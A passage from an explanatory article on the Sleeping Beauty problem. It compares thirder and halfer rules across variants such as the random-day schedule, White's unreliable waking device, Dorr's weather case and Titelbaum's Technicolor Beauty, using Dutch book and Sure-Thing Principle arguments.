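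The same calculation is simpler under Toggled. The chance of a waking is 3/4 on either day, so the divisor is 3/4 whatever q is, and her credence in heads is 1/3. The argument no longer depends on the assumption about q, which is the easiest part to dispute. A halfer can still refuse to treat "this day is a waking day" as evidence.

According to a popular account of the problem's history, the random day goes back further still, to unpublished examples in which Zuboff used a large number of days, N, with a waking on every day after one result of the toss and on a single random day after the other. This is hard to confirm, because Elga (2000) credits Zuboff's unpublished work with examples "of this kind" but doesn't describe them. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, discusses a related case. The organizers of a game toss a coin 75 times for each drugged sleeper in an enormous hotel, and wake only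 those whose tosses match a pattern fixed in advance. A player who wakes hears these rules, and then hears that the organizers may instead have woken everyone. Zuboff argues that the player should strongly favor the second possibility, because it makes his own waking much more likely. If we replace the rooms with days and the many sleepers with one forgetful sleeper, we get something close to the random-day puzzle, so the attribution is plausible, but the hotel game is a different case.

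### The sure-thing argument

Button and colleagues rely on what they call the Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle, which they adapt from the statistician Leonard Savage's principle about choice. Under their principle, if your credence in A would be r whether you learned that C is true or that C is false, it should be r already. For example, if you would be 60 percent confident that a friend will come to dinner whether you learned that her train was late or that it was on time, you should be 60 percent confident before you check the trains.

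If these hypothetical credences are conditional probabilities, the principle is a theorem. P(A) is a weighted average of P(A given C) and P(A given not-C), so if both equal r, P(A) does too. Button and colleagues hold that a reasonable person's hypothetical credences must obey the principle however we understand those credences. They don't insist on reading them as conditional probabilities, because some halfers reject that reading.

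The argument then goes as follows.

1. Halfers give heads 1/2 in Classic and 1/2 under the Tuesday schedule. Toggled is one or the other, depending on the day coin, so they must give heads 1/2 under Toggled as well.
2. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty the date whenever she wakes. If she learns that it is Monday, she can rule out exactly one possibility, that the main coin landed heads and the day coin picked Tuesday. This leaves 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.
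3. If she learns that it is Tuesday, her credence in heads should be 1/3 for the same reason.
4. She knows that it is either Monday or Tuesday. By the Sure-Thing Principle, her credence in heads should be 1/3 before anyone tells her which.

Step 4 contradicts step 1, so Button and colleagues conclude that halfing is untenable.

A halfer would still violate the Sure-Thing Principle if she gave up step 1 and said 1/3 under Toggled but 1/2 in Classic. Karlander and Spectre's point about new information may make this answer tempting, since the point is clearest when neither day was sure to be a waking day. Suppose the researchers tell her how the day coin landed, but not what day it is. If it landed heads, she is in Classic, and if it landed tails, she is in the Tuesday schedule. A halfer says 1/2 in both cases, so by the principle she should say 1/2 before hearing about the day coin. If she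 also accepts steps 2 and 3, the principle requires her to say 1/3. No answer to Toggled satisfies both requirements, so changing her answer only changes which one she violates. A thirder avoids this conflict because her credence is 1/3 whether she learns the day, the result of the day coin, or neither.

Cian Dorr, Meacham, Michael Titelbaum and Conitzer made similar arguments earlier. In these, Beauty gets some seemingly irrelevant information when she wakes, such as the color of a piece of paper, which can stand in for the day, and halfers who follow a particular rule must then change their answer. Button and colleagues think their argument is more general because it assumes nothing about which rule a halfer follows. Their paper has a second argument, based on schedules called Informed and Displayed, in which Beauty also wakes on the day she would otherwise sleep through.

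Button and colleagues put the paper in an online archive in April 2023. An early version is dated May 2023 and a later one June 2024. As of December 2026, the paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal or received a published reply.

### The three rules under Toggled

There are four possible wakings: heads-Monday, heads-Tuesday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday. Under the Thirder Rule, their weights are 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 3/2. Dividing by that sum gives each heads waking 1/6 and each tails waking 1/3, so heads gets 1/3 in total. Under both halfing rules, each of the four wakings gets 1/4, so heads gets 1/2.

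When Beauty learns that it is Monday, the rules work like this:

- Thirder Rule: heads-Monday and tails-Monday remain, with weights 1/4 and 1/2. Heads gets 1/3.
- Halfer Rule: she strikes out the world in which she wakes only on Tuesday. The surviving heads world has prior probability 1/4 and the tails world has 1/2, so heads gets 1/3.
- Sampling Rule: she strikes out the same world, but also takes into account that only half the wakings in the tails world are on Monday. The weights are 1/4 and 1/4, so heads gets 1/2.

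| Credence in heads | On waking | Told "Monday" | Told "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder Rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sampling Rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Of the three rules, only the Halfer Rule violates the Sure-Thing Principle. Someone who follows it accepts steps 2 and 3, as Button and colleagues point out, but has credence 1/2 in Heads on waking.

The Sampling Rule obeys the principle. Button and colleagues' claim that any halfer must violate it, whatever rule she uses, is too strong, because a Lewisian can reject step 2. They defend that step by saying that it needs only elementary probability. Under Toggled, "Today is Monday" is partly a worldly matter, because it rules out the world in which Beauty wakes only on Tuesday. A Lewisian agrees, but adds that if the coin landed tails, Beauty might just as well have been hearing "Tuesday" now, whereas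 in the surviving heads world she could only hear "Monday". Ruling out a heads world counts against heads, this difference counts in favor of it, and under Toggled the two cancel exactly.

Toggled also spares the Lewisian the credence of 2/3 that embarrassed her in Classic, since learning the date leaves her at 1/2.

### Reflection before and after the date

The Sure-Thing Principle looks like Reflection, which Elga rejects, so Button and colleagues distinguish the two. Reflection connects Beauty's credences at different times, while the Sure-Thing Principle connects what she believes now with what she would believe if she had further information. The two principles agree if she is about to learn whether C is true and nothing else relevant will change before then. They can disagree if something else relevant does change, as it does when Beauty falls asleep on Sunday and wakes up not knowing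 the date.

On Sunday, her credence in heads is clearly 1/2, and she knows what credence she will have on waking. By Reflection, her credence on waking should also be 1/2, in Toggled as in Classic. By the Sure-Thing Principle, it should be 1/3 if steps 2 and 3 are right. The Sure-Thing Principle is compatible with her credence of 1/2 on Sunday, since she is then certain that it is neither Monday nor Tuesday. Button and colleagues therefore reject Reflection and keep the Sure-Thing Principle.

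But Beauty also spends a few minutes awake before she hears the date. Nobody tampers with her memory during those minutes, and she will recognize the announcement when it comes, so the usual excuses for violating Reflection don't apply. Someone who follows the Halfer Rule wakes with credence 1/2 in heads, knowing that in a few minutes her credence will drop to 1/3.

This removes one of the rule's main attractions. In Classic, it was the only one of the three rules that satisfied Reflection both on waking and after the announcement that it was Monday. Under Toggled, the Sampling Rule does so instead, because her credence is 1/2 on Sunday, on waking and after hearing the date. Each of the halfing rules satisfies Reflection under one schedule and violates it under the other, so halfers drawn to their view by Reflection have no rule here that satisfies it under both.

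The thirder drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking in both schedules. Conitzer defends her in Classic by saying that we shouldn't consider Monday apart from Tuesday, when she may be asleep. Her position is better under Toggled, because we can consider the days separately. She has a 3/4 chance of being awake on Monday, with credence 1/3 in heads, and a 1/4 chance of sleeping through it. If she could notice that she was asleep, she would be certain of heads. Counting that certainty, her expected credence for Monday is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as on Sunday. The calculation is the same for Tuesday.

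### A Dutch book

Button and colleagues mention that there is a simple Dutch book for the Sure-Thing Principle, and leave the details to the reader. It uses a bet on not-A, a bet on A that is void if C is false, and a bet on A that is void if C is true. In Beauty's case, A is heads and C is "it is Monday". Suppose that on waking her credence in heads is 1/2, but that it would be 1/3 if she knew the date. A bookmaker buys three tickets from her, each worth 6 dollars if it wins:

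- a ticket on tails, for 3 dollars;
- a ticket on heads that is void unless it is Monday, for 2 dollars;
- a ticket on heads that is void unless it is Tuesday, for 2 dollars.

One of the heads tickets is always void, so she refunds the 2 dollars she received for it. She keeps 5 dollars from the other two tickets, but one of them must win, so she pays out 6 dollars and loses 1 however the coins landed and whatever day it is.

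In general, this argument for the principle is about as good as Dutch books usually are. It is weaker against Beauty because after tails she makes the same bets on both days, so Arntzenius's point about bets that count twice applies. A halfer who allows for the repetition will ask 4 dollars for the tails ticket, even though her credence in tails is 1/2, and she then breaks even. If the bookmaker avoids the repetition by tossing a third coin to choose one day for his offer, the offer is evidence of tails, since she is certain to receive it after tails but has only an even chance of being awake to receive it after heads. Under the Halfer Rule, her credence in heads falls to 1/3 as soon as she hears the offer, and again she doesn't lose.

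Beauty might also question the price of the void-unless tickets. Under the Halfer Rule, heads-Monday and tails-Monday each have credence 1/4 before the announcement, so 3 dollars looks fairer than 2 for a ticket on heads that is void unless it is Monday. The bookmaker can meet this objection by buying the tails ticket first and waiting until she knows the date to buy a plain ticket on heads. The problem of repetition is harder for him to avoid. The case against the Halfer Rule therefore rests less on the betting argument than on the oddity of having a credence that she knows she will give up, whichever day is announced.

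### An observer who knows the date

Rejecting step 2 has its own drawback. Nobody seems to have discussed this reply to Button and colleagues in print, but both the reply and its drawback follow from applying the Sampling Rule to their schedule.

Suppose a technician who knows the date and the rules of the experiment comes to work on Monday and sees through a window that Beauty is awake. If the coins had put her only waking on Tuesday, he would have found her asleep. His credence in heads should therefore fall from 1/2 to 1/3. He hasn't lost any memories or lost track of time, so a halfer has no reason to object to this update.

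He then goes in and tells Beauty that it is Monday. They now have the same relevant information, which is that she is awake on Monday in an experiment whose rules they both know. If she follows the Sampling Rule, she will still say 1/2 and he will still say 1/3, however long they talk about it.

Frequencies support the technician's view. In 400 runs of the experiment, Beauty will be awake on about 300 Mondays, and the coin will have landed heads in about 100 of those runs. Each run has only one Monday, so counting tosses instead of wakings gives the same result.

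Conitzer describes a similar clash in an example from John Pittard, where two participants in an experiment have the same information but Pittard's form of halfing gives them different credences. The Sampling Rule has the same consequence there, while the Halfer Rule avoids it. Conitzer adds that a third party could easily make money from the disagreement. In our case, the third party could buy a ticket from the technician for 2 dollars that pays 6 dollars if the coin landed heads, and sell it to Beauty for 3. Each would consider their price fair, and the third party would make a dollar without risk.

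Pittard accepts the disagreement. He thinks two people can sometimes have the same evidence, communicate freely, and still be right to believe different things. Zuboff, in *The Perspectival Nature of Probability and Inference*, defends a related claim about probability in general. In his example, a million players each draw a bead from an urn and look at it in private. In the "hard" game only one bead is blue, and in the "easy" game all of them are. If a player thought the two games equally likely beforehand and then finds his bead is blue, he should think the easy game a million times more likely than the hard one. Suppose a viewer watches this player on television, and the organizers would have shown a player with a blue bead in either game. The viewer sees the same blue bead but learns nothing about which game is being played. Zuboff holds that the viewer should endorse the player's inference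 even though he cannot share it.

This probably doesn't help the Lewisian. Zuboff's player would have looked at his bead whatever its color, while the viewer was going to see a blue one in any case. The technician resembles the player, since he would have looked through the window on Monday whether or not Beauty was awake. So Beauty could be right to disagree with him only if she resembled the viewer.

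Suppose the researchers film every waking, choose one of the films at random, and show it to a visitor together with its date. If he sees a Monday waking, his credence in heads should stay at 1/2. A Monday film was certain if Beauty woke only on Monday, impossible if she woke only on Tuesday, and had an even chance if she woke on both days. This is the Lewisian's calculation. The researchers did choose a film for the visitor, and if the technician heard about the choice, he would move to 1/2 as well. But nobody chooses a waking for Beauty, who has both after tails. The Sampling Rule gives the right answer for someone who learns about the experiment through a random draw, and it isn't clear why Beauty should reason as though she were that person.

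### Biased day coins and longer experiments

The day coin doesn't have to be fair. Let p be the probability that the heads waking, if there is one, falls on Monday. Classic has p = 1, the Tuesday schedule has p = 0, and Toggled has p = 1/2. Whatever p is, Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes is 1/3 for a thirder and 1/2 for both kinds of halfer.

The value of p does affect her credence in heads if she learns the date. Learning that it is Monday rules out the world in which she wakes only on Tuesday, leaving a weight of p/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The Thirder Rule and the Halfer Rule therefore both give heads p/(1 + p) on Monday and, by the same reasoning, (1 − p)/(2 − p) on Tuesday. The Sampling Rule halves the weight of tails, because only half of the tails wakings are on the day in question, and gives heads 2p/(1 + 2p) on Monday and (2 − 2p)/(3 − 2p) on Tuesday.

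| p | Thirder and Halfer Rules, told "Monday" | Thirder and Halfer Rules, told "Tuesday" | Sampling Rule, told "Monday" | Sampling Rule, told "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Classic) | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 3/7 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 (Toggled) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 3/7 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| 0 (Tuesday) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |

As stated, the Sure-Thing Principle applies only when p is exactly 1/2, since the two hypothetical credences have to be equal, but the reasoning behind it extends naturally to other cases. If your credence in A would be below 1/2 whether you learned that C is true or that C is false, it should already be below 1/2. The Halfer Rule violates this extended principle whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. When p = 0.99, for example, the experiment matches Classic in all but one heads run in a hundred. Someone who follows the rule wakes with credence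 1/2, knowing that learning it is Monday would lower it to about 0.497 and learning it is Tuesday would lower it to about 0.01.

In Classic, the announcement "Monday" leaves her credence in Heads at 1/2, so she violates neither version of the principle. But "Tuesday" would lower it to 0, and she thinks there is a 1/4 chance that it is Tuesday. The average of the credences she expects to have after the announcement is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/8, which is below her present 1/2. The Halfer Rule already produces an expected drop in Classic, and the random day only spreads it over both announcements, so that she can foresee it without calculating an average. Under the other two rules, her average credence after the announcement always equals her credence before it.

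Adding days makes the drop much larger. Suppose the experiment lasts N days, with a waking every day after tails and one waking on a random day after heads, as in the version the popular account attributes to Zuboff. On waking, a thirder's credence in heads is 1/(N + 1). If she learns the date, the remaining heads worlds have a total prior probability of 1/(2N), compared with 1/2 for tails, so her credence is still 1/(N + 1). Under the Halfer Rule, learning the date lowers her credence from 1/2 to 1/(N + 1), whichever date it is. Under the Sampling Rule, her credence stays at 1/2.

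| Credence in heads | 2 days | 7 days | 365 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder Rule, before and after hearing the date | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/366 | 1/1,001 |
| Halfer Rule, before | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halfer Rule, after | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/366 | 1/1,001 |
| Sampling Rule, before and after | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

(The formulas for p and N are instances of a more general one. If the heads waking falls on a given day with probability d, the Thirder and Halfer Rules both give heads d/(1 + d) when Beauty learns that it is that day. This is below 1/2 unless she was certain to wake on that day.)

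With 1,000 days, someone who follows the Halfer Rule wakes up with a credence of 1/2 in heads, but knows that learning the date will lower it to 1/1,001, whatever the date is. This weakens Bostrom's objection that extra wakings make thirders too sure of tails, because under the random-day schedule the Halfer Rule requires her to be just as sure once she knows the date. She can still object that Beauty shouldn't have this credence before learning the date, but not that it is absurd for someone in Beauty's position.

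The Lewisian's disagreement with the technician also grows. In 2,000 runs of the 1,000-day experiment, Beauty will be awake on day 400 about once after heads and about 1,000 times after tails, so a technician who finds her awake that day has credence 1/1,001 in heads. If he told a Lewisian Beauty the date, she would still bet on heads at even odds.

### What the Halfer Rule's defenders can say

A halfer who agrees that her credence should be 1/3 once she knows the day has to reject the Sure-Thing Principle, at least where C is a self-locating proposition. She can start from Joel Pust's view, reported by Button and colleagues, that the credence one should have on learning a self-locating fact is not a conditional probability. Under the Halfer Rule, the two differ in Toggled. When Beauty wakes, her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday is 1/2, because heads-Monday and tails-Monday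 each have credence 1/4. When she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads becomes 1/3. The principle is a theorem only for conditional probabilities, so she can reject it here without contradicting the probability calculus.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but Button and colleagues expected the reply, so they stated the principle for hypothetical credences of any kind. The principle's appeal doesn't depend on the theorem. Beauty knows that one of two things is true, and that her credence would be 1/3 whichever she found to be true. Pust's denial allows her to have a different credence before she finds out, but gives her no reason to.

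Halpern's distinction between a proposition being true and someone learning it doesn't provide one either. Winkler's reply to that distinction in Classic also works here, because Beauty knows in advance that the researchers will announce the day.

The steadfast halfer, who assumes on waking that this is her first waking, escapes the argument in a different way. Under Toggled she would wake with credence 1/4 in heads-Monday, 1/4 in heads-Tuesday, 1/2 in tails-Monday and 0 in tails-Tuesday. Her credence in heads would therefore be 1/2, and she can update by ordinary conditionalization. Learning that it is Monday would lower her credence in heads to 1/3, and learning that it is Tuesday would raise it to 1. She keeps the Sure-Thing Principle and rejects step 3, but to do so she must become certain of heads when she learns that it is Tuesday, the same absurd result she got under the Tuesday schedule.

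Perhaps the best defense of the Halfer Rule rests on the worldly facts that Beauty learns. When she hears "Monday" or "Tuesday", she learns that the experiment includes a waking on that day. Either fact is evidence for tails. But after tails both facts are true, so they aren't alternatives and can't play the roles of C and not-C. If only worldly facts bear on the coin, the Sure-Thing Principle therefore doesn't apply. The real alternatives are that she wakes only on Monday, only on Tuesday, or on both days. Her credence in heads would be 1, 1 and 0 respectively, which averages to 1/2 when weighted by the prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

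The difficulty is that someone who expects to hear one of two compatible facts doesn't normally shift her credence in the same direction whichever one she hears. Suppose a researcher calls Beauty's sister on Wednesday and names one day on which Beauty woke, choosing at random if there were two. If he names Monday, the sister shouldn't lower her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. She would have had the same reason to lower it if he had named Tuesday, so she could have lowered it before the call. She should stay at 1/2, because after tails he might have named the other day.

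A defender of the Halfer Rule has to explain why Beauty shouldn't make the same allowance when she hears the date. The obvious explanation is that nobody chooses which fact she hears. After tails she hears both, one on each day, and forgets the first before she hears the second. That is a good reason not to follow the Sampling Rule, but thirders can use it too. If Beauty hears both announcements after tails, then tails also gives her two occasions to wonder which one is coming, while heads gives her only one.

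## A waking that may not happen, and marks seen on waking

In every schedule so far, Beauty could be certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once. Halfers rely on this when they argue that waking gives her no evidence about the coin. White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, considers a case in which she may not wake at all, and argues that halfers handle it better than thirders.

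### White's waking device

White imagines a device that wakes Beauty with probability c each time the researchers switch it on. They switch it on whenever they would have woken her in Classic, once after heads and twice after tails. If c is 1, the schedule is Classic. If c is lower, she may sleep through the whole experiment, more likely after heads, when the device has only one chance to wake her. Waking is therefore evidence for tails, and White says that even ardent halfers must agree.

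| Coin | Device | Prior probability | Wakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | wakes her | c/2 | 1 |
| Heads | fails | (1 − c)/2 | 0 |
| Tails | wakes her on both days | c²/2 | 2 |
| Tails | wakes her on one day only | c(1 − c) | 1 |
| Tails | fails on both days | (1 − c)²/2 | 0 |

Under the Thirder Rule, heads gets a weight of c/2. The tails case with two wakings has probability c²/2 and counts twice, and the tails cases with one waking add c(1 − c), so tails gets a total weight of c. This is twice the weight of heads, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3 whatever c is.

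Under the Halfer Rule, she eliminates the worlds in which she never wakes and counts each of the others once. Heads again has weight c/2, while tails has c²/2 + c(1 − c), which is half of 1 − (1 − c)². Her credence in heads is therefore c/(c + 1 − (1 − c)²), or 1/(3 − c). The Sampling Rule gives the same credence because all her wakings feel alike. The two rules differ only if she then learns that it is Monday, in which case the Sampling Rule gives heads 2/(4 − c) and the other two rules give 1/2.

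| c | Thirder Rule, on waking | Both halfing rules, on waking | Thirder and Halfer Rules, told "Monday" | Sampling Rule, told "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Classic) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 10/29 | 1/2 | 20/39 |

As c approaches 0, the halfer's credence in heads on waking approaches 1/3, because two wakings in the same run become rare. Suppose c is 0.1 and the researchers run the experiment 2,000 times. About 100 of the 1,000 heads runs will contain a waking. About 190 of the 1,000 tails runs will contain at least one, for a total of about 200 tails wakings. A halfer who counts runs gets 100/290, and a thirder who counts wakings gets 100/300.

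White objects that the thirder's answer is 1/3 for every c, because both premises of Elga's argument still hold. If Beauty learned that the coin landed tails, she would still think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, since the device has the same chance of waking her on each day. If she learned that it was Monday, she would still give heads 1/2, since nobody has tossed the fair coin yet. White shows that an argument by Arntzenius and Dorr, which adds a waking after heads, also gives 1/3 for every c.

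But the strength of her new evidence depends on c. She is 1.5 times as likely to wake at least once after tails as after heads when c is 0.5, and 1.9 times as likely when c is 0.1. White concludes that her credence in heads, whatever its exact value, must vary with c to some degree.

In his more dramatic version, the researchers use the device on one day after heads and on 25 days after tails. If c is 0.1, she has a 10 percent chance of waking at all after heads and about a 93 percent chance after tails. If c is 1, she is certain to wake either way. A halfer's credence in heads is about 0.097 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A thirder's is 1/26 in both, despite this large difference in the evidence.

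### Awake at least once, or awake today

Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, agrees that a thirder must say 1/3 for every c, but sees nothing wrong with that. He thinks White has overlooked some of the evidence. When Beauty wakes, she learns that the researchers have woken her *today*. This is logically stronger than the statement that she is awake at least once during the experiment, and she should update on the strongest thing she has learned.

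Horgan's calculation has three steps.

1. Beauty sets aside the fact that she is awake, and considers only that today is Monday or Tuesday and that the coin is fair. Heads-Monday, heads-Tuesday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday then have probability 1/4 each.
2. The chance that the researchers wake her today is c in three of these cases and 0 in heads-Tuesday. The probability that she is in a given case and awake is therefore c/4 for each of the three, which adds up to 3c/4.
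3. She updates on being awake today. Dividing c/4 by 3c/4 gives 1/3 for each of the three cases, and c cancels out.

He calls this synchronic updating because she works out the probabilities in the first step after waking, rather than using those she held on Sunday.

The first step is open to the same objection as Karlander and Spectre's calculation, that Beauty never actually has such credences. Horgan and Mahtani (2013), in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, defend this general kind of updating and argue that their version avoids two objections Joel Pust raised to earlier thirder arguments.

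Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, offers a way to reach the same credences without setting aside the fact that Beauty is awake. In Russell's example, you wake up with no idea where you are or what day it is, and you read some trustworthy index cards one at a time. From the first two you learn that it is Monday or Tuesday and that someone has tossed a fair coin. The four combinations of day and result then have probability 1/4 each, even though you already know that you are awake. From the third card you learn that you don't wake on Tuesday if the coin landed heads, which rules out heads-Tuesday and leaves the other three with 1/3 each.

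Beauty has all this evidence too, and Russell thinks the order in which she got it shouldn't matter. He doesn't think this settles the answer, because she may have further evidence that bears on the coin. But a halfer then has to say what that further evidence is.

Horgan grants that White's case is a problem for thirders like Elga, who say that Beauty learns nothing relevant in Classic. He may be conceding too much. A thirder's odds on tails are the product of two factors. The first is the probability that Beauty wakes at least once after tails divided by the probability that she does after heads, which is 2 − c. The second is the average number of wakings in a tails run with at least one, which is 2/(2 − c).

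| c | How strongly "awake at least once" favors tails | Average wakings in a tails run that has any | Odds on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.05 | 2 to 1 |

The evidence White describes gets stronger as c falls, and the thirder takes it into account. The second factor weakens at the same rate, because a tails run becomes less likely to contain a second waking. In the version with 25 days, the two factors are 1 and 25 when c is 1, and about 9.3 and 2.7 when c is 0.1. Elga can accept this explanation without calling the second factor "information". White can insist that Beauty's credence must still vary only if he gives the number of wakings no weight, and whether that number should count is the point at issue in Classic. His argument shows that halfing extends naturally to uncertain wakings, but it gives a thirder little reason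 to change her mind.

The device also counts against Burock's claim that being awake is no evidence for someone who can never find herself asleep. With c below 1, she still can't find herself asleep, yet halfers agree that waking is evidence for tails. In Russell's simpler example, he wants evidence that he is popular but would rather not hear that he isn't, so he asks a friend who knows to wake him tonight only if he is popular. If he finds himself awake, he has evidence that he is popular, and he ran no risk of learning the opposite.

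Beauty's credence in heads can fall on waking but never rise, because she would sleep through the outcome that would raise it. When c is 0.5, she has a 5/8 chance of waking at some point, after which a halfer gives heads 2/5. She has a 3/8 chance of sleeping throughout, in which case the probability of heads is 2/3. The weighted average is 5/8 × 2/5 + 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/2, which matches her credence before the experiment.

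### Weather through a skylight

Dorr's *A challenge for halfers* answered White's paper while it was awaiting publication, using a case that turns the same reasoning against halfers. Beauty is certain to wake, as in Classic, but her room has a skylight. The weather can be in any of n states, which she considers equally likely, and each day's weather is independent of the other day's and of the coin. Nothing else varies between wakings.

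Suppose she wakes and sees rain. She has learned a new worldly proposition, that at some point in the experiment she wakes while it is raining. The probability of this was 1/n after heads and, because she wakes twice, 1 − (1 − 1/n)² after tails. If she updates on it as White would have her update on being awake, her credence in heads becomes 1/(3 − 1/n).

This is White's formula with 1/n in place of c. A waking on which she sees rain is like a waking that the device brings about with probability 1/n, and the Halfer Rule treats the two alike. The simplest case is a single random bit. On each day she wakes, the researchers show her a 0 or a 1, chosen by a fair coin. Here is how she updates on seeing a 0:

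- The heads worlds are "0" and "1", with prior probability 1/4 each. She strikes out the second.
- The tails worlds are "0 then 0", "0 then 1", "1 then 0" and "1 then 1", with 1/8 each. She strikes out only the last.
- The surviving weights are 1/4 for heads and 3/8 for tails, so her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

A 1 would also have lowered her credence in heads to 2/5, and more bits lower it further. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, a 2018 post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a Beauty whose only experience after waking is a series of random bits. Her credence in heads starts at 1/2, falls to 2/5 after one bit, 4/11 after two and 8/23 after three, and approaches 1/3 as she sees more bits.

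Dorr points out that real wakings have many such details, including shadows on the ceiling, traffic noise, and whether Beauty is hungry. A halfer who reasons like White should therefore have a credence very near 1/3, and should answer 1/2 only in the far-fetched case where Beauty is certain that the two wakings would be exactly alike. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* uses the same fact to argue for 1/3. Dorr is also a thirder, but thinks it is obviously wrong that extraneous details like the weather could matter.

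He says they are irrelevant because evidence has a self-locating part as well as a worldly part. As n grows, the worldly part supports tails more strongly and the self-locating part supports it less strongly, and the two changes cancel for the same reason as in White's case. If she sees one random bit, say 0, the Thirder Rule gives heads a weight of 1/4. It gives tails a total weight of 1/2, because it counts "0 then 0" twice and each of the two mixed worlds once. Her credence in heads is therefore 1/3, as it was before she saw the bit.

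Dorr would have Beauty answer 1/2 instead of 1/3 if she is sure that the universe contains no other rational beings and that tails would double the length of her conscious life. He thinks 1/3 is exactly right only when the expected total amount of conscious, minimally rational life doesn't depend on the toss, but that in ordinary cases the difference from 1/3 is negligible. Getting 1/3 even when Beauty is alone, he says, would require an implausible prior bias toward worlds with more inhabitants. The Thirder Rule makes no such exception, so a thirder can agree with Dorr about the weather without accepting the rule in every case.

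### Why the Sampling Rule ignores the bit

Dorr writes that he can see only one way to make her credence depend on n, and he is probably right. But a halfer can let it depend on c without letting it depend on n. The Sampling Rule multiplies each world's probability by the share of her wakings in that world on which she sees a 0. That share is 1 in the surviving heads world, 1 in "0 then 0", and 1/2 in each of the mixed tails worlds. The weights are 1/4 for heads and 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/4 for tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. It also stays at 1/2 for any number of equally likely marks.

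The Lewisian can therefore accept White's result and reject Dorr's comparison. Beauty treats her present waking as drawn from a pool of wakings. A failure of the device removes a waking from that pool, but showing her a 1 instead of a 0 does not.

The drawback is that her credence depends on what a failed device would have done. Suppose a failed device wakes her anyway and lights a red lamp. A Lewisian who wakes and sees no lamp then has credence 1/2 in heads, since the expected share of wakings without a lamp is c whether the coin lands heads or tails. If a failed device leaves her asleep instead, her credence on waking is 1/(3 − c). When c is 0.1, her credence is 1/2 in the first case and 10/29 in the second, and the difference comes entirely from wakings that she knows are not the present one. Under the Thirder Rule and the Halfer Rule, the lamp makes no difference.

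### Technicolor Beauty

Random marks can coincide on the two days, but Titelbaum (2008) devised a case in which they never do. A friend on the research team rolls a fair die on Sunday night. If the result is odd, he leaves red paper where Beauty will see it on Monday and replaces it with blue paper on Tuesday. If the result is even, he reverses the order. Beauty knows about this arrangement, and the die roll is independent of the coin toss. She wakes and sees, say, red paper.

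The Halfer Rule now lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. She rules out the heads world in which Monday's paper is blue, which had probability 1/4. The other heads world remains, with probability 1/4, and so do both tails worlds, with 1/2 between them, because after tails she sees each color once. Heads therefore has 1/4 of the remaining 3/4, which is 1/3. Blue paper would also have lowered her credence to 1/3, since it would rule out the other heads world and no tails world.

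Under the Thirder Rule, her credence in heads is 1/3 before and after she sees the paper. Under the Sampling Rule, it is 1/2 before and after, since each color appears on half the wakings in either tails world.

These figures are the same as those for Toggled, with "red" and "blue" in place of "Monday" and "Tuesday". The heads waking falls at random on the red-paper day or the blue-paper day, and seeing the paper rules out half the heads worlds, as the announcement of the date did in Toggled. If the die is loaded so that red comes first with probability r, seeing red gives heads a credence of r/(1 + r) under both the Thirder Rule and the Halfer Rule, as a biased day coin did in Toggled.

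Technicolor differs from Toggled in one way, which makes it harder for halfers. Toggled changed the days on which Beauty wakes, so one could say that the date had become relevant because the waking day was random. In Technicolor, Beauty wakes on exactly the same days as in Classic, and the researchers add only colored paper.

Titelbaum uses the colored paper to argue for 1/3 in the original problem. He finds that problem difficult because "today" refers to a different day on Sunday than it does when Beauty wakes, and she has no other name for the day of her waking. With the paper, she can call it "the red-paper day", which means the same thing on Sunday as it does later. On Sunday she was certain that she would be awake on the red-paper day if the coin landed tails, and gave this probability 1/2 if it landed heads. When she sees red, she learns that she is awake on that day. Ordinary conditionalization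 then gives heads a probability of (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2), or 1/3. The argument doesn't assume that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, or anything about what she should believe on learning that it is Monday.

A halfer may accept all this but reply that the colored paper has changed the problem. Titelbaum answers by considering the moment after Beauty wakes but before she notices the paper. Her situation is then the same as in Classic, except that she knows something about what her friend will do. She knows that she is about to see red or blue, and that her credence in heads should be 1/3 either way. So it should already be 1/3, and it must also be 1/3 in Classic. Button and colleagues later stated this reasoning as the Sure-Thing Principle, which anyone who follows the Halfer Rule already has to reject because of Toggled.

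One formula covers all these cases. Suppose Beauty has some evidence on waking, and let p be the probability that, if the coin landed tails and one of the two days supplied this evidence, the other did too. If the evidence had probability q of occurring on a given day, the probability that it occurred at least once is q after heads and 2q − pq after tails. The Halfer Rule therefore gives heads a credence of 1/(3 − p), which *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* derives for differences between wakings. The researchers could produce any credence between 1/3 and 1/2 by making her two wakings identical with the right probability and different otherwise.

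| Schedule | p | Thirder Rule | Halfer Rule | Sampling Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, with identical wakings | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
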